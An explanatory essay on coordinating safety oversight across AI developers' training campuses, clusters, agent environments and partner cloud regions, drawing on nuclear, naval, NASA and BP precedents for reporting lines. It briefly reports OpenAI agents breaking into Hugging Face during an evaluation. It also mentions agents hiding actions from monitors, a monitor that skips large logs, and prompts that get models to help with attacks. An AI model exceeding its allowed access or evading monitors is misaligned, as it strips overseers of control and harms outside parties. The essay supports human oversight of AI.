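# Coordinating safety oversight across several AI training and deployment sites

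## Sites, safety officers and the central safety function

Coordinating safety oversight across sites means holding one organisation to a single safety standard when its hazardous work happens in several places under different managers. Nuclear operators, oil companies, space agencies and biological laboratories have long faced this problem, and many of them adopted their present arrangements after an accident. Developers of advanced AI systems now face it too. They train models on a few very large computing campuses, test them on smaller clusters, and use their own AI agents, which are models that act by running commands and using software tools, to work on internal code. They also answer customers' requests from data centres in many regions, including many data centres owned by other companies.

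A site is a place or computing environment with its own managers, access rules and hazards. It may be a fenced campus, a cloud region (a group of data centres that a provider runs as one unit) or an environment that exists only in software. A workload is one computing job run at a site, such as a training run, an evaluation or a group of agents at work.

### Who does what

Line management means the managers responsible for a site's output. They are also the first people responsible for its safety, since they decide which work goes ahead and how. The site safety officer is whoever has the job of checking that the site's work is safe, whatever their local title. The central safety function is the company-wide group that sets safety rules, checks that sites follow them and collects safety information from every site. Above them is the board, the directors who answer for the company as a whole.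 Directors seldom visit a site, so they depend on what the others report.

Site safety officers and the central safety function work together to share information, keep a common plan and enforce it. Suppose an engineer on a research cluster notices that the software monitoring the company's agents skips any log file above a certain size. The engineer can fix it there in ten minutes, but if twenty other sites run the same monitor, they still have the flaw, and the engineer probably doesn't know which sites they are. So the site safety officer sends an event report, which shares a record of an accident, near miss or warning sign beyond the site where it happened. The central safety function can then change the common plan, the single set of safety rules, thresholds and duties that applies at every site.

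One of the twenty sites may be unable to install the new version for a month. It needs an approved exception, a recorded, time-limited permission to depart from the plan. Somebody has to check whether the other sites made the change. The measure is coverage, the share of sites or workloads to which a safety control actually applies. If a site keeps running without the fix and the danger is serious, somebody needs stop authority, the right to halt work on safety grounds without first getting the line manager's consent.

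Coordinating safety across sites depends in large part on independent oversight, in which people check the work of managers they do not report to. A site safety officer whose pay and promotion depend on the manager of the training run can do useful work but does not provide independent oversight.

### One plant or several

The nuclear industry has written guidance on how the number of sites should shape these arrangements. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members run nuclear plants and review one another's performance, developed a guideline on the subject with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Independent Oversight* (Selting, 2018) allows a company with a single plant to combine plant-level and corporate oversight. A company with several plants and a large head office needs a corporate oversight function in addition to the units at its plants, although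 the wording is "may need" in the introduction and "will need" in the chapter on organisation. The corporate function complements the plant units and does not replace them.

Selting gives little direct argument for the difference, but the description of overseers' daily work supplies one. At a plant they attend the important meetings, walk through the buildings, follow shift handovers and watch investigations while these are still under way, so they have to be on site. Other oversight work combines many such observations with performance figures and past events, to assess the whole fleet and find causes that several events share. At a company with one plant, both jobs concern the same plant. Once there is a second plant, overseers based at just one of them cannot see that both rely on the same weak pump, or that one has slipped below the standard the other keeps. Head office itself then needs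 oversight too, since its decisions about money and staff now affect places its members rarely visit.

Dividing the work creates a risk that each level will assume the other has checked. Selting therefore wants companies to write down who is responsible for which part and to pay special attention to how the parts interact. The guideline includes two sample structures, one with a single head of oversight over everyone and one with separate plant and corporate functions, but prescribes neither. Selting acknowledges that the advice is expert opinion. The guideline does not compare the accident records of companies that divided oversight with those of companies that did not.

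The Safety Directors Forum, a group of senior executives in the British nuclear industry, published *Independent Oversight* in 2024. The paper describes a general expectation that every nuclear site has an independent oversight function, so that directors can get information from people outside operational management. Staff in that function should have authority to go anywhere and look at anything, and a way to raise concerns outside their own management chain. The guidance is voluntary and does not prescribe an organisational structure.

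A more general scheme, the three lines model, comes from a professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the managers who deliver the company's products and are responsible for the risks of doing so. The second line supports them with expertise, monitoring and challenge. It remains part of management and, in the IIA's view, is never fully independent of it, whatever its reporting lines. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board, takes no management decisions and examines the work of the other two. In July 2026 the IIA replaced the position paper that set out the model with a statement aimed mainly at boards, but Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure stayed the same. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a 2015 survey of internal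 auditors in which 75% of respondents worked for organisations that followed the model, but found no good study of whether it reduces risk. Schuett also found no signs that AI companies had adopted it by then.

In these terms line management is the first line, while the site safety officer and the central safety function normally both belong to the second. The model sorts people by what they do and doesn't cover how many of them should sit at each site and how many at the centre, so a company with many sites has to decide that itself. The model does show one difference between an AI developer's central safety function and WANO's corporate overseers. Selting wants overseers to stay out of choosing and carrying out corrective measures, which keeps them from judging their own work. A central safety function that writes the rules and then checks compliance with them lacks that independence, so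 someone else, most obviously internal audit, has to check it.

### What counts as a site for an AI developer

The boundary of a nuclear plant is rarely in doubt, because a fence surrounds the site and one director is in charge of what happens inside it. AI developers' sites are fenced too, but another company often runs the buildings inside.

Training campuses most resemble the nuclear plant. The places where OpenAI trains its most capable models include a site with Oracle in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). OpenAI chose SB Energy to build and operate the buildings at another campus, in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI keeps control of the design, down to how the chips form clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*. Meta is building a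 cluster of about one gigawatt in New Albany, Ohio, that connects chips in several buildings. Its first stage has helped train the company's Muse Wonder models, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*.

At OpenAI's campuses, "the manager of the site" can mean two people at two companies: one who keeps the power and cooling running, and one who runs the training job, quite possibly from another city. Schuett assigns the lowest level of responsibility for AI risk at research labs to the leads of individual research projects. On that view, the line manager responsible for what a model learns in Abilene is a researcher who may never have visited the site.

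Customers never see the experiments, trial runs and tests of unfinished models on research clusters. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing to calculate how the company's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 was divided. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, while at least $5.93 billion, or about two thirds, went to training, research and internal use. A safety group that watched only customer traffic would therefore miss most of the company's computing.

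Internal use adds another kind of site, the environment where a developer's own agents write code, start experiments and change company systems. It needs no building of its own and may share racks with a research cluster. It differs from other sites in its permissions. Agents there hold working credentials to internal systems and may run on a model the company has not released. The access rules list what an agent may read, run and alter, and the managers are those who run the software teams whose work the agents do.

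A developer also has regions where it serves its models, that is, runs finished models to answer requests. Serving and training can share the same hardware. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes Rainier, a cluster where Anthropic's Claude ran on a million of Amazon's own chips. One unnamed source placed it in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of the chips answered requests. In the evening Anthropic used some of them for training runs, which it paused by day when demand rose, so racks that held a released model by day could hold an unfinished one at night.

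Developers also want regions of their own, but most of the people with physical access to these sites may work for other companies. Anthropic told investors that it is shifting from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centres and directly leased chips, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, outside partners supply the property and power and operate the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity, as summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Macquarie (2026) announced a similar venture, Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic.

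The developer has even less control in partners' clouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide Anthropic with computing and distribute its models, but they are also its investors, customers and competitors in building models. CNA quotes Anthropic's warning that these companies' incentives may not fully match its interests. The person who checks safety in a partner's region may therefore be the partner's employee, and the common plan should specify how much of the developer's rulebook that person has to follow.

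The list of sites changes quickly, and so does the work at each. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, and UA.News reports that Anthropic's own software distributes workloads among four families of chips. A workload on such a system has no permanent site. Some of the capacity could also be temporary, because either side can end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027.

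For a developer like this, site boundaries are most useful where access rules and managers change. Several buildings form one site if they share the same management and permissions, as Meta's cluster may well do. A customer-facing service and an environment for internal agents are separate sites even when they are in the same building.

### Workers' safety and models' safety

People at these sites can be hurt in ordinary industrial accidents. Construction at Abilene has brought up to 9,000 workers onto the site. *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026) reports nearly 20 million working hours, more than 14,000 safety inspections, no work-related deaths and a rate of recordable incidents about 2.5 times below the benchmark for non-residential construction. Souders is an Oracle executive who was answering press allegations of poor conditions, so these figures are part of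 the company's defence. Still, US regulators define the incident rate, employers record it, and it can be compared with a national benchmark, whereas model safety has no equivalent measure.

Officers responsible for physical safety and those responsible for model behaviour also need different training. In an undated job advertisement, *Environmental Health & Safety Lead*, OpenAI seeks one person to set standards for all its data centres, investigate serious incidents and near misses, and see that scattered sites and outside contractors follow the same requirements. The hazards listed include high voltage, lifting, confined spaces and fire, but not model behaviour. Someone trained in these hazards can judge whether an electrician may work on a live circuit, but has no particular means of judging whether an agent has started to hide its actions from a monitor. The reverse is true of a specialist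 in testing models.

For physical hazards, OpenAI has described something very close to a central safety function, with common standards, audits, incident reports and a route to senior executives. This is encouraging for anyone who doubts that such a structure can cover many sites and contractors, but the description comes from an advertisement, which shows what OpenAI intends rather than how well the arrangement works.

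Worker safety and model safety both involve the power supply. Cutting the electricity is one way to halt a model, and the people who can do it work for whoever runs the building. An electrical fault could also disable the computers that monitor a group of agents while the agents keep running elsewhere. The people responsible for each kind of safety have few reasons to talk in their daily work, and good engineering is reducing those reasons further. When OpenAI had to reboot four major network switches while training a recent frontier model, its new network design meant that operations staff no longer needed to coordinate this with the teams running the training jobs. This works very well for production, but the officers for worker safety and model safety need to agree in advance on how to handle emergencies, because their routine work will not lead them to do so.

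### Three hard cases

A site is defined by its managers, access rules and hazards. At a power plant, all three have the same boundaries, but in three situations at AI developers they do not.

**One training run across two campuses.** Microsoft has linked its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire, with dedicated fibre-optic cable. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains how they are meant to share a single training job. Each chip processes its own slice of the training data and sends its results to all the others, and then all of them update the model at the same time, so a slow part delays the rest. The company accepts the distance because land and electricity are hard to find in one place. Microsoft named no finished model trained across both campuses, but OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, and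 the practice could well spread. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that a developer could split even a ten-gigawatt run among sites without adding much to training time or construction costs.

A training run split across two campuses is one workload at two sites, since each campus has its own buildings, staff and doors. Both campuses are training the same model, so two safety officers who assessed it separately could reach opposite verdicts. One of them, or someone in the central safety function, has to lead for the run as a whole. Each campus officer remains responsible for local matters, above all who can enter. Controlling entry matters more than it would at a single campus because, if both campuses hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a thief needs to get past only the weaker of the two sets of guards.

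OpenAI calls training in lockstep a "failure amplifier" because a single network fault can stall the entire job. A safety stop in Atlanta would likewise stall a shared run in Wisconsin. An officer's authority to stop a shared run therefore extends beyond the officer's own site, whether or not anyone has planned for it.

After finishing a model, a developer copies its weights to every region that will serve it. Each region has its own managers and access rules, and counts as a site. The hazard from the model itself is the same at every site. If a particular prompt gets the model to help with an attack, it will probably work in every region with the same safeguards. This is a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several sites or safeguards at once.

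Selting explains the layers of oversight at a nuclear plant, from colleagues checking one another to outside regulators, as a way to have different people examine the same plant with different methods, so that they do not all miss the same thing. Repeated checks on copies of a model serve this purpose only if the checks differ. Suppose each test misses a given flaw one time in ten. Three regions using independent tests would all miss it about one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they ran the same test on the same weights, they would normally get the same result, and the chance that all three miss the flaw would stay close to one in ten.

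Each region therefore has little reason to repeat the central tests of the model. Regional officers should check what can differ between regions, including whether the request filters are switched on, whether the logs arrive, who can copy the weights, and what hardware the model runs on. Hardware matters because Anthropic serves its models on several kinds of chip, each with its own software, and a fault in one kind of chip or its software can affect only some copies of a model.

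An agent can start in one environment and act in another. For example, an engineer asks an agent in the internal coding environment to speed up a program. The agent edits the code, then uses a stored password to start a trial on the research cluster. The model behind the agent may be running in a separate data centre. At least three locations are therefore relevant: where the weights run, where the agent got its task and permissions, and where its commands take effect.

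The definition gives a usable answer if access rules take priority. Once the agent uses one of the research cluster's permissions, the cluster's rules apply to it, and the safety officer there has a say in whether it continues. The officer for the coding environment remains responsible for having sent it. A contractor who travels between two power plants similarly obeys the rules of whichever plant he is in. But a guard checks the contractor's badge at the gate, whereas an agent can cross in less than a second, in hundreds of copies, without anyone at either site noticing. An agent can also cross into another company's systems, as OpenAI agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

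The definition handles this case worst because it establishes whose rules apply on each side of a boundary but makes no one responsible for the crossing itself. Two site safety officers could each do their job properly and still see only half of what the agent did. Somebody has to join the records from both sides, and of the four actors, only the central safety function is in a position to do this routinely.

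A developer needs a named person responsible for each important workload, wherever it runs, and a site safety officer who knows the environment it runs in. Hazards from models follow the workload, which is a reason to assign an officer to each large training run or group of agents. Those officers alone would not be enough, because anyone who wants to stop a workload has to act on passwords, doors, logging systems and power switches, which do not move with it.

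### What carries over from a physical plant

Much of the plant model still applies to AI sites. Someone local still decides who gets in and what they may do there, conditions differ between sites, and outside contractors do much of the work. Local knowledge is also still valuable. Schuett collects criticisms of the three lines model, including that people in the second line may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. An officer who works among the engineers every day is harder to mislead in this way than someone at head office who reads monthly reports.

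Closeness to a site has a drawback that nuclear operators call "home blindness". Selting warns that overseers can develop it when they stay too long in one place, and advises against recruiting a plant's overseers from its own staff where there is a choice. An AI developer with few people who understand its training systems will find that advice hard to follow, because the people best able to check a training run are often those who helped to build it.

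The nuclear model fails to carry over mostly where it relies on a hazard having a fixed location. Distance from a reactor offers protection, but a model's hazard goes wherever its weights, agents or users go. The chips in a cluster like Rainier can also switch from serving to training within a day, so a morning inspection is little guide to what the cluster will be doing that evening. Nuclear companies know years ahead which plants they will be running, while an AI developer can gain or lose sites within a few months.

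Safety officers may not need to be physically present at AI sites. A nuclear overseer who never visited the plant would be of little use, because so much of the evidence is in how people handle equipment. Much of the evidence about a model is in logs, which an officer can read from anywhere. When a site exists only in software, being present has to mean having the accounts needed to see what happens there and attending the meetings where its managers make decisions. One officer can therefore oversee several similar sites, which no one could do for several reactors hundreds of miles apart.

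### An invented developer with 25 sites

The table illustrates these arrangements with an invented developer and invented numbers. The mix of sites resembles what real developers disclose, with training in a few places and serving in many, mostly through partners.

| Kind of site | Number | What runs there | What the site safety officer most needs to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus | 2 | Large training runs, sometimes one run across both | Access to unreleased weights; warning signs during training |
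| Evaluation cluster | 1 | Tests of dangerous abilities, some with safeguards switched off | Whether the isolation of the tests holds |
| Environment for internal coding agents | 1 | Agents that change the company's own code and systems | Permissions; actions that reach other sites |
| Partner cloud region | 21 | Copies of released models that answer customers | Filters, logs and access by the partner's staff |

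The number of sites covered is a poor measure of risk. Partner regions make up 21 of the 25 sites, so if the central safety function installs a new monitor in all of them, it can truthfully report 84% coverage to the board. But the monitor would not cover any training runs, evaluations or internal agents, and the unreleased models are at the other four sites. The board would also need to see coverage by type of workload.

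The same developer shows why companies with many sites tend to want a central safety function. If its 25 sites all reported directly to one another, they would need 300 two-way links (25 × 24 ÷ 2), whereas reporting through a centre takes 25. Most of the 300 links would carry nothing of interest, since near-identical partner regions have little to report to each other, but nobody can know beforehand which few will matter. The centre is also a possible source of common-cause failure. If its staff misread a report or write a bad threshold into the common plan, all 25 sites inherit the mistake.

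## To whom the site safety officer reports

A central safety function gets much of its information about a site from the safety officer who works there. If the manager whose work the officer checks also decides the officer's pay, promotion and next job, an honest report can damage the officer's career. The officer may then write a more guarded report, and head office may never learn what it left out.

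### Three reporting designs

Under site reporting, the officer answers to the site manager. Under central reporting, the officer may work at the site every day but answers to the central safety function. Under dual reporting, the officer answers to both, and they divide the decisions.

| Decision about the officer | Site reporting | Central reporting | Dual reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires | Site manager | Central safety function | One side chooses and the other agrees |
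| Who pays | The site's budget | A central budget | Either budget, by agreement |
| Who appraises | Site manager | Central safety function, perhaps after hearing the site manager | Both |
| Who can remove | Site manager | Central safety function | One side, with or without the other's consent |

Dual reporting covers a wide range of arrangements. Companies often draw it as a solid line to one superior and a dotted line to the other, but this reveals little unless the reader also knows who can dismiss the officer without anyone else's agreement. An officer with a dotted line to head office effectively reports to the site if the site manager alone can dismiss them.

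Nuclear guidance differs on how high in the organization oversight must be separated from operations. Selting wants oversight staff to be independent of department heads and line managers, and to report only to the most senior officers of the station or the company. This would allow an officer to report to the station's director. The Safety Directors Forum is stricter. It advises companies to avoid managing oversight staff through the operational line wherever possible, and suggests having a safety director or equivalent manage them instead. Officers who cannot get a serious concern resolved should also be able to take it to the chief executive or another board member.

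The stricter advice seems right for any site whose director has an output target. A station director can settle a dispute between the maintenance department and the safety officer fairly enough, but is a poor judge of a complaint that the whole station is running too hard. According to Selting, having one head of oversight who reports directly to the board and senior officers also prevents the people under scrutiny from changing the message before it gets there.

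### Naval Reactors: headquarters staff who work at the site

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, is a long-running example of central reporting. It is responsible for the reactors in the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers from design to disposal, and it keeps field offices at the shipyards and laboratories that do the work. NASA (2003) described these arrangements in a report on an exchange of safety practices with the Navy.

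Naval Reactors treats its field offices as part of headquarters. Senior people from headquarters in Washington lead them, and often return there to fill the top technical and management posts. Field heads' best career prospects therefore depend on what senior people at headquarters think of them, and a shipyard manager has little to offer them or threaten them with. Headquarters also controls who joins. Three senior staff and the director, a four-star admiral, interview every engineer who wants to work there. Engineers commit to five years, and the programme then offers the best the chance to stay.

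The field offices are large. In 2003 they had about 240 people, nearly two in five of the total staff, while headquarters had about 380. Each laboratory had about 70 field staff and each shipyard had between 6 and 20.

The head of each field office talks privately with the director at least every two weeks. The heads and their technical assistants also write to the director every two weeks, and each author must discuss the letter with the headquarters specialists on its subject. Because the assistants write too, it is harder for a field head to withhold information. The heads of the main contractors also send the director reports every two weeks, so the director can compare the field office's account of a problem with the contractor's.

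Headquarters also does its own inspections rather than relying only on the residents. Rickover, who founded the programme and was still running it, told Congress in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979) that field and headquarters staff both inspected crews in the fleet, and that he reviewed the results himself. The practice continued after his death. Barrett (2018) reports that headquarters specialists and the local office together spent a week evaluating nuclear work at Electric Boat, which builds submarines. The residents know the yard's habits but may have grown used to them, which the visitors have not had time to do.

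In his testimony, Rickover also objected to sharing responsibility. He argued that when several people share it, nobody really has it, because each can blame another when something goes wrong. He was objecting to two people owning one job, which is different from one person having two superiors, so this is a weaker argument against dual reporting than it may seem. Rickover himself held one post in the Navy and another in the civilian atomic energy agency, precisely so that one person would be responsible for both halves of the work. A company that chooses dual reporting can largely meet his objection by naming the one person who must act on each hazard, regardless of who signs the officer's appraisal.

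Naval Reactors is an imperfect precedent for independent oversight because the same organisation is fully responsible for both the programme's results and its safety. The NASA team found that Naval Reactors had made safety so much a part of everyone's job that it needed no separate safety office. Its field staff are independent of the shipyard, but they work for the organisation that wants the ship. Two features probably reduce this conflict. The director serves for eight years, long enough to live with the consequences of a bad shortcut, and the contractors that run the laboratories earn a fixed fee with no bonuses. Shipbuilding contracts, however, reward low cost and speed, so the pressure on safety is stronger in the shipyards.

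By 2003 the programme had accumulated 5,400 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. It is unclear how much of this record is due to the reporting line, since the programme also chose conservative designs, trained operators for at least a year and kept many of its engineers for decades. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, Bowman credited a culture of safety. Rickover warned against looking for a single cause, and told Congress about an admiral whose conventionally powered ships had serious engineering problems. The admiral asked for a copy of one Naval Reactors procedure, expecting it to solve them, but it did not.

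### NASA after Columbia

NASA's exchange with the Navy began in August 2002. Six months later the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven, and the accident inquiry examined NASA's reporting lines.

In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that shuttle safety staff depended for their resources on the shuttle programme, whose work they were supposed to challenge, and that pressure over cost and schedule could influence their judgement without anyone intending it. The Board recommended that the safety office at NASA headquarters have direct authority over the whole shuttle safety organisation, and its own budget. It also recommended that an independent engineering authority take responsibility for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver, so that a programme could no longer relax a rule that was delaying a launch.

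The NASA team that studied the Navy had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. It suggested that NASA strengthen its independent safety groups, even though Naval Reactors, which it had just examined, had no separate safety office. At Naval Reactors, specialist engineers outside the project offices have to agree to every critical decision, so disagreement is part of the ordinary work. An agency whose project managers can decide without such agreement has more need of a separate group to check their decisions.

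At a House hearing that autumn, the chairman of the Science Committee, Sherwood Boehlert, said NASA's first ideas for reorganising fell significantly short, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. NASA eventually settled on what it calls technical authority, which it divides among engineering, safety, and health and medical specialists. The authority runs from the agency's head through headquarters and the directors of NASA's centres to specialists who work alongside each project but are not funded by it. A project manager needs these specialists' formal agreement to accept a serious remaining risk, and either side can take a disagreement up its own chain, as far as the agency's head.

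This is a form of dual reporting, but a centre's safety staff still work for the centre's director, so it falls short of the direct line from headquarters that the Board wanted for the shuttle. It is still more than site reporting, because NASA separates the people who run centres from the people who run projects. The centre director provides staff and buildings, while the project manager has to deliver the spacecraft on time. An officer who answers to the centre director is therefore under less schedule pressure, though hardly free of it, because the centre would lose jobs if it lost its big projects.

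### EDF's safety line

The French electricity company EDF gives its safety engineers independence from the control room but keeps many of them inside the plant. Each day at its French nuclear stations, a safety engineer and the shift manager separately assess the state of the reactors, then compare conclusions. If they disagree, the question goes up to the station's management. The engineers belong to a safety and quality group whose head reports to the station director.

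Above them, the division that runs the French reactors has its own nuclear inspectorate, and an Inspector General for nuclear safety answers to the head of the whole company and publishes a yearly report. Safety staff at the French sites thus report within the site, with central checks above them. At its British stations, EDF has instead had resident assurance staff answer to a central function outside the station's management.

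The daily comparison is worth copying whoever the safety officer reports to. It makes the engineer reach a view before hearing the manager's, and it leaves a record of each disagreement. But it protects the engineer best against pressure from the shift manager. If the station director is pressing to stay on the grid, the engineer depends on the inspectorate or the Inspector General to notice, and neither is there every day.

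### BP's central function and the deaths at Toledo

BP moved to central reporting after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. It was the company's second disaster in five years, after the fire and explosion at its Texas City refinery. In September 2010 the incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a Safety and Operational Risk function whose head would report directly to him. The function's own experts would work inside BP's operating units, including refineries, where they would audit compliance with common standards and could intervene in technical work.

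BP counted 74 leaks and similar process accidents in its most serious category in 2011, 43 in 2012 and 20 in 2013. But BP was also spending heavily on maintenance and selling assets, including the Texas City refinery, to pay for the spill, and a smaller company has fewer leaks. The fall is consistent with a useful safety function, but it cannot show how much the reporting line contributed.

On 20 September 2022 a fire killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, at the refinery BP operated near Toledo, Ohio. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its findings in 2024. During an upset at the plant, liquid naphtha, a light and highly flammable petroleum product, overflowed into pipes meant for fuel gas. Workers trying to drain the naphtha released it onto the ground, where the vapour caught fire. Alarms had sounded in the control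 room more than 3,700 times in the preceding twelve hours or so. The Board criticised the protection against overflow, the number of alarms and the way the refinery handled abnormal situations.

Toledo shows that a company can adopt central reporting after one disaster and still have a fatal accident of a familiar kind. It is much weaker evidence on whether central reporting works, because there is no similar refinery with a different reporting line to compare it with. BP had also reorganised the whole company in 2020, so the 2010 design may no longer have been in force. To blame the reporting line, an investigator would need to find an officer who knew about the overflow hazard and played it down, or one who reported it and got no answer from the centre. The Board's main findings concern problems with equipment, alarms and procedures, all of which a fully independent safety officer could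 have missed.

### The argument for central reporting

None of these cases isolates the reporting line from everything else. The argument for central reporting therefore rests mostly on its premises.

**Site managers bear the cost of safety measures.** Stopping a machine hurts the manager's figures the same week, and those figures never show the accident that the stop prevented. For AI developers, the cost is unusually easy to calculate. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, or about $49 million a day. Pausing a training run that used a tenth of that capacity would idle about $5 million of computing every day, and the company would also lose time against competitors. It is hard to dispute that managers bear this cost, although they also suffer when a site has an accident, and some care a great deal about preventing one.

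**People soften their findings about those who control their income.** The best test of this is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many industrial plants to commission a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system, in which each plant's auditor was assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians remeasured a random sample of the same chimneys and outlets. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

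Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Even auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

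This is strong evidence that who chooses and pays the checker can matter enormously, but there are limits to how far it applies to site safety officers. The auditors were outside firms competing for customers, and a salaried engineer with professional pride and colleagues to face may be less likely to give in to pressure. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing who paid the auditors. A company that changed only its reporting lines would copy only part of what worked in Gujarat. It could copy more by having the central safety function repeat a random sample of each officer's checks, and by judging officers on whether the results match.

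The conclusion that the officer's career should depend on people outside the site does not follow from the first two premises alone. Those people must also have less interest in the site's output, and head office wants the output too. Central reporting helps mainly where a site manager has local targets that head office would not defend if it knew how much they reduced safety. It does little when the chief executive is the one rushing. A government's resident inspectors avoid that problem because they report to someone outside the company.

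The officer's next job also matters. Selting recommends bringing experienced people from the line into oversight for two to four years and then sending them back, and expects them to return as better managers. This is sensible, since it keeps oversight staff up to date and gives line managers colleagues who understand the work. But an officer may soon be working for someone they are now criticising. Naval Reactors has less of this problem because its field heads often go back to headquarters. A company without enough headquarters posts could promise officers that their next job will be under a different manager, and have the central safety function arrange it.

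### Objections to central reporting

Safety officers can report to head office and still work at the site, which critics of central reporting often overlook when they say that people from head office don't understand the site. Naval Reactors put up to 20 people in a shipyard and about 70 in each laboratory, and it gave new headquarters engineers six months at its own reactor engineering school, so its staff knew the technology. The objection is much stronger against a company that adopts central reporting to save money and covers ten sites with a few visiting officers. It also has some force where the officer comes from outside the site, as the Safety Directors Forum recommends, because a newcomer needs months to learn which written procedures people actually follow.

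A more serious worry is that site staff will withhold information from the officer. Engineers may speak freely to a colleague who shares their boss but say very little to someone they regard as head office's informer. The Forum recommends giving officers a formal right to enter every room and read every document, but that doesn't get them invited to the conversation where someone admits that a test looked odd. Oversight staff can earn some of the engineers' trust by behaving predictably. The Forum suggests telling managers in advance what an assessment will cover, discussing the draft findings with them and recording good work along with the bad. Naval Reactors' parallel letters are a cruder remedy, since a contractor who hides a problem from the field office has to assume that someone else will report it in their own letter.

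An officer on the site manager's own staff may hear more but be less willing to pass it on. Whether the centre ends up knowing more or less will vary from site to site, and the four cases above do not settle it. The Gujarat auditors, for example, had the pollution readings but did not record them accurately.

The last objection is that managers may stop feeling responsible for safety once somebody else has the job. If an officer has to sign every decision, a manager can come to treat the signature as proof that the work is safe. Selting and the Safety Directors Forum both try to prevent this by keeping overseers out of the work itself. The Forum lets overseers give advice and, in some companies, confirm that a major decision is sound, but the manager who makes the decision remains responsible for it. An overseer who recently took part in decisions on a subject should have a colleague assess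 that subject instead.

Naval Reactors is much more involved in its contractors' work, and its headquarters approves technical requirements in detail. It still expects the contractors to act as though no overseer would catch their mistakes. It has managed this for decades, which suggests that close central control and local responsibility can coexist, at least in an organisation that selects its people so carefully. A company with high turnover should be more cautious about how many decisions need the officer's signature.

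On balance, there is a good case for letting the centre control the officer's pay, appraisal and removal, though it rests more on one strong experiment in another setting and on reasoning about incentives than on accident records. The objections are mostly reasons to keep the officer physically close to the work and to leave decisions with the managers. Dual reporting can work just as well if the site manager's influence over the officer is limited to setting daily priorities and commenting in writing on the officer's performance.

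### Reporting lines at AI developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, created a central safety post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and describes it in unusual detail. Under the October 2024 version, the officer oversees how the company carries out the policy and decides with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its abilities. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, which matters because Anthropic relies heavily on partners' clouds. Staff can report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer can go to the board.

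Anthropic gave the post that month to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan had the technical knowledge and standing for his objections to be taken seriously, but he then held both a senior research job and the job of checking research. Naval Reactors combines the two responsibilities in a similar way, but its director serves a fixed eight-year term and answers to a separate body, Congress.

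The October 2024 policy creates one officer for the whole company. It does not mention a counterpart at a training campus or research cluster, or in a partner's region, so it does not specify who would hire or remove one. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and may have internal roles it has not described publicly.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews evidence about dangerous abilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. A committee of the board oversees the process. This framework, too, is organised around models and describes no safety officers for individual sites. For physical safety, by contrast, OpenAI has advertised for one person to set health and safety standards across all its data centres.

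OpenAI has also placed safety researchers inside other teams. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would integrate the members more closely into research across the company. Safety specialists who sit with the engineers can catch problems early, and a company can seat them there without changing who appraises their work. But if a safety researcher's promotion depends on the head of a training project, the researcher in effect reports to the site, even if the company didn't intend that.

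At an AI training campus, one company may run the building while a research lead at another company runs the training job inside it. A safety officer who reported to the building's manager would be free of the pressure to finish the model, much as a NASA specialist under a centre director is some distance from the launch schedule. But that officer might know nothing about models. The officer for a large run most needs independence from the research lead, who should therefore have no control over the officer's career, even if the two work in different cities.

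The safety officer in the environment for internal coding agents probably needs the strictest separation from its managers. Those managers benefit directly from giving agents wider permissions, because the software gets written faster, and they can usually do so without anyone outside the team noticing. The officer needs daily access to logs and code, and close contact with the engineers, but someone other than the engineering manager can still write the officer's appraisal.

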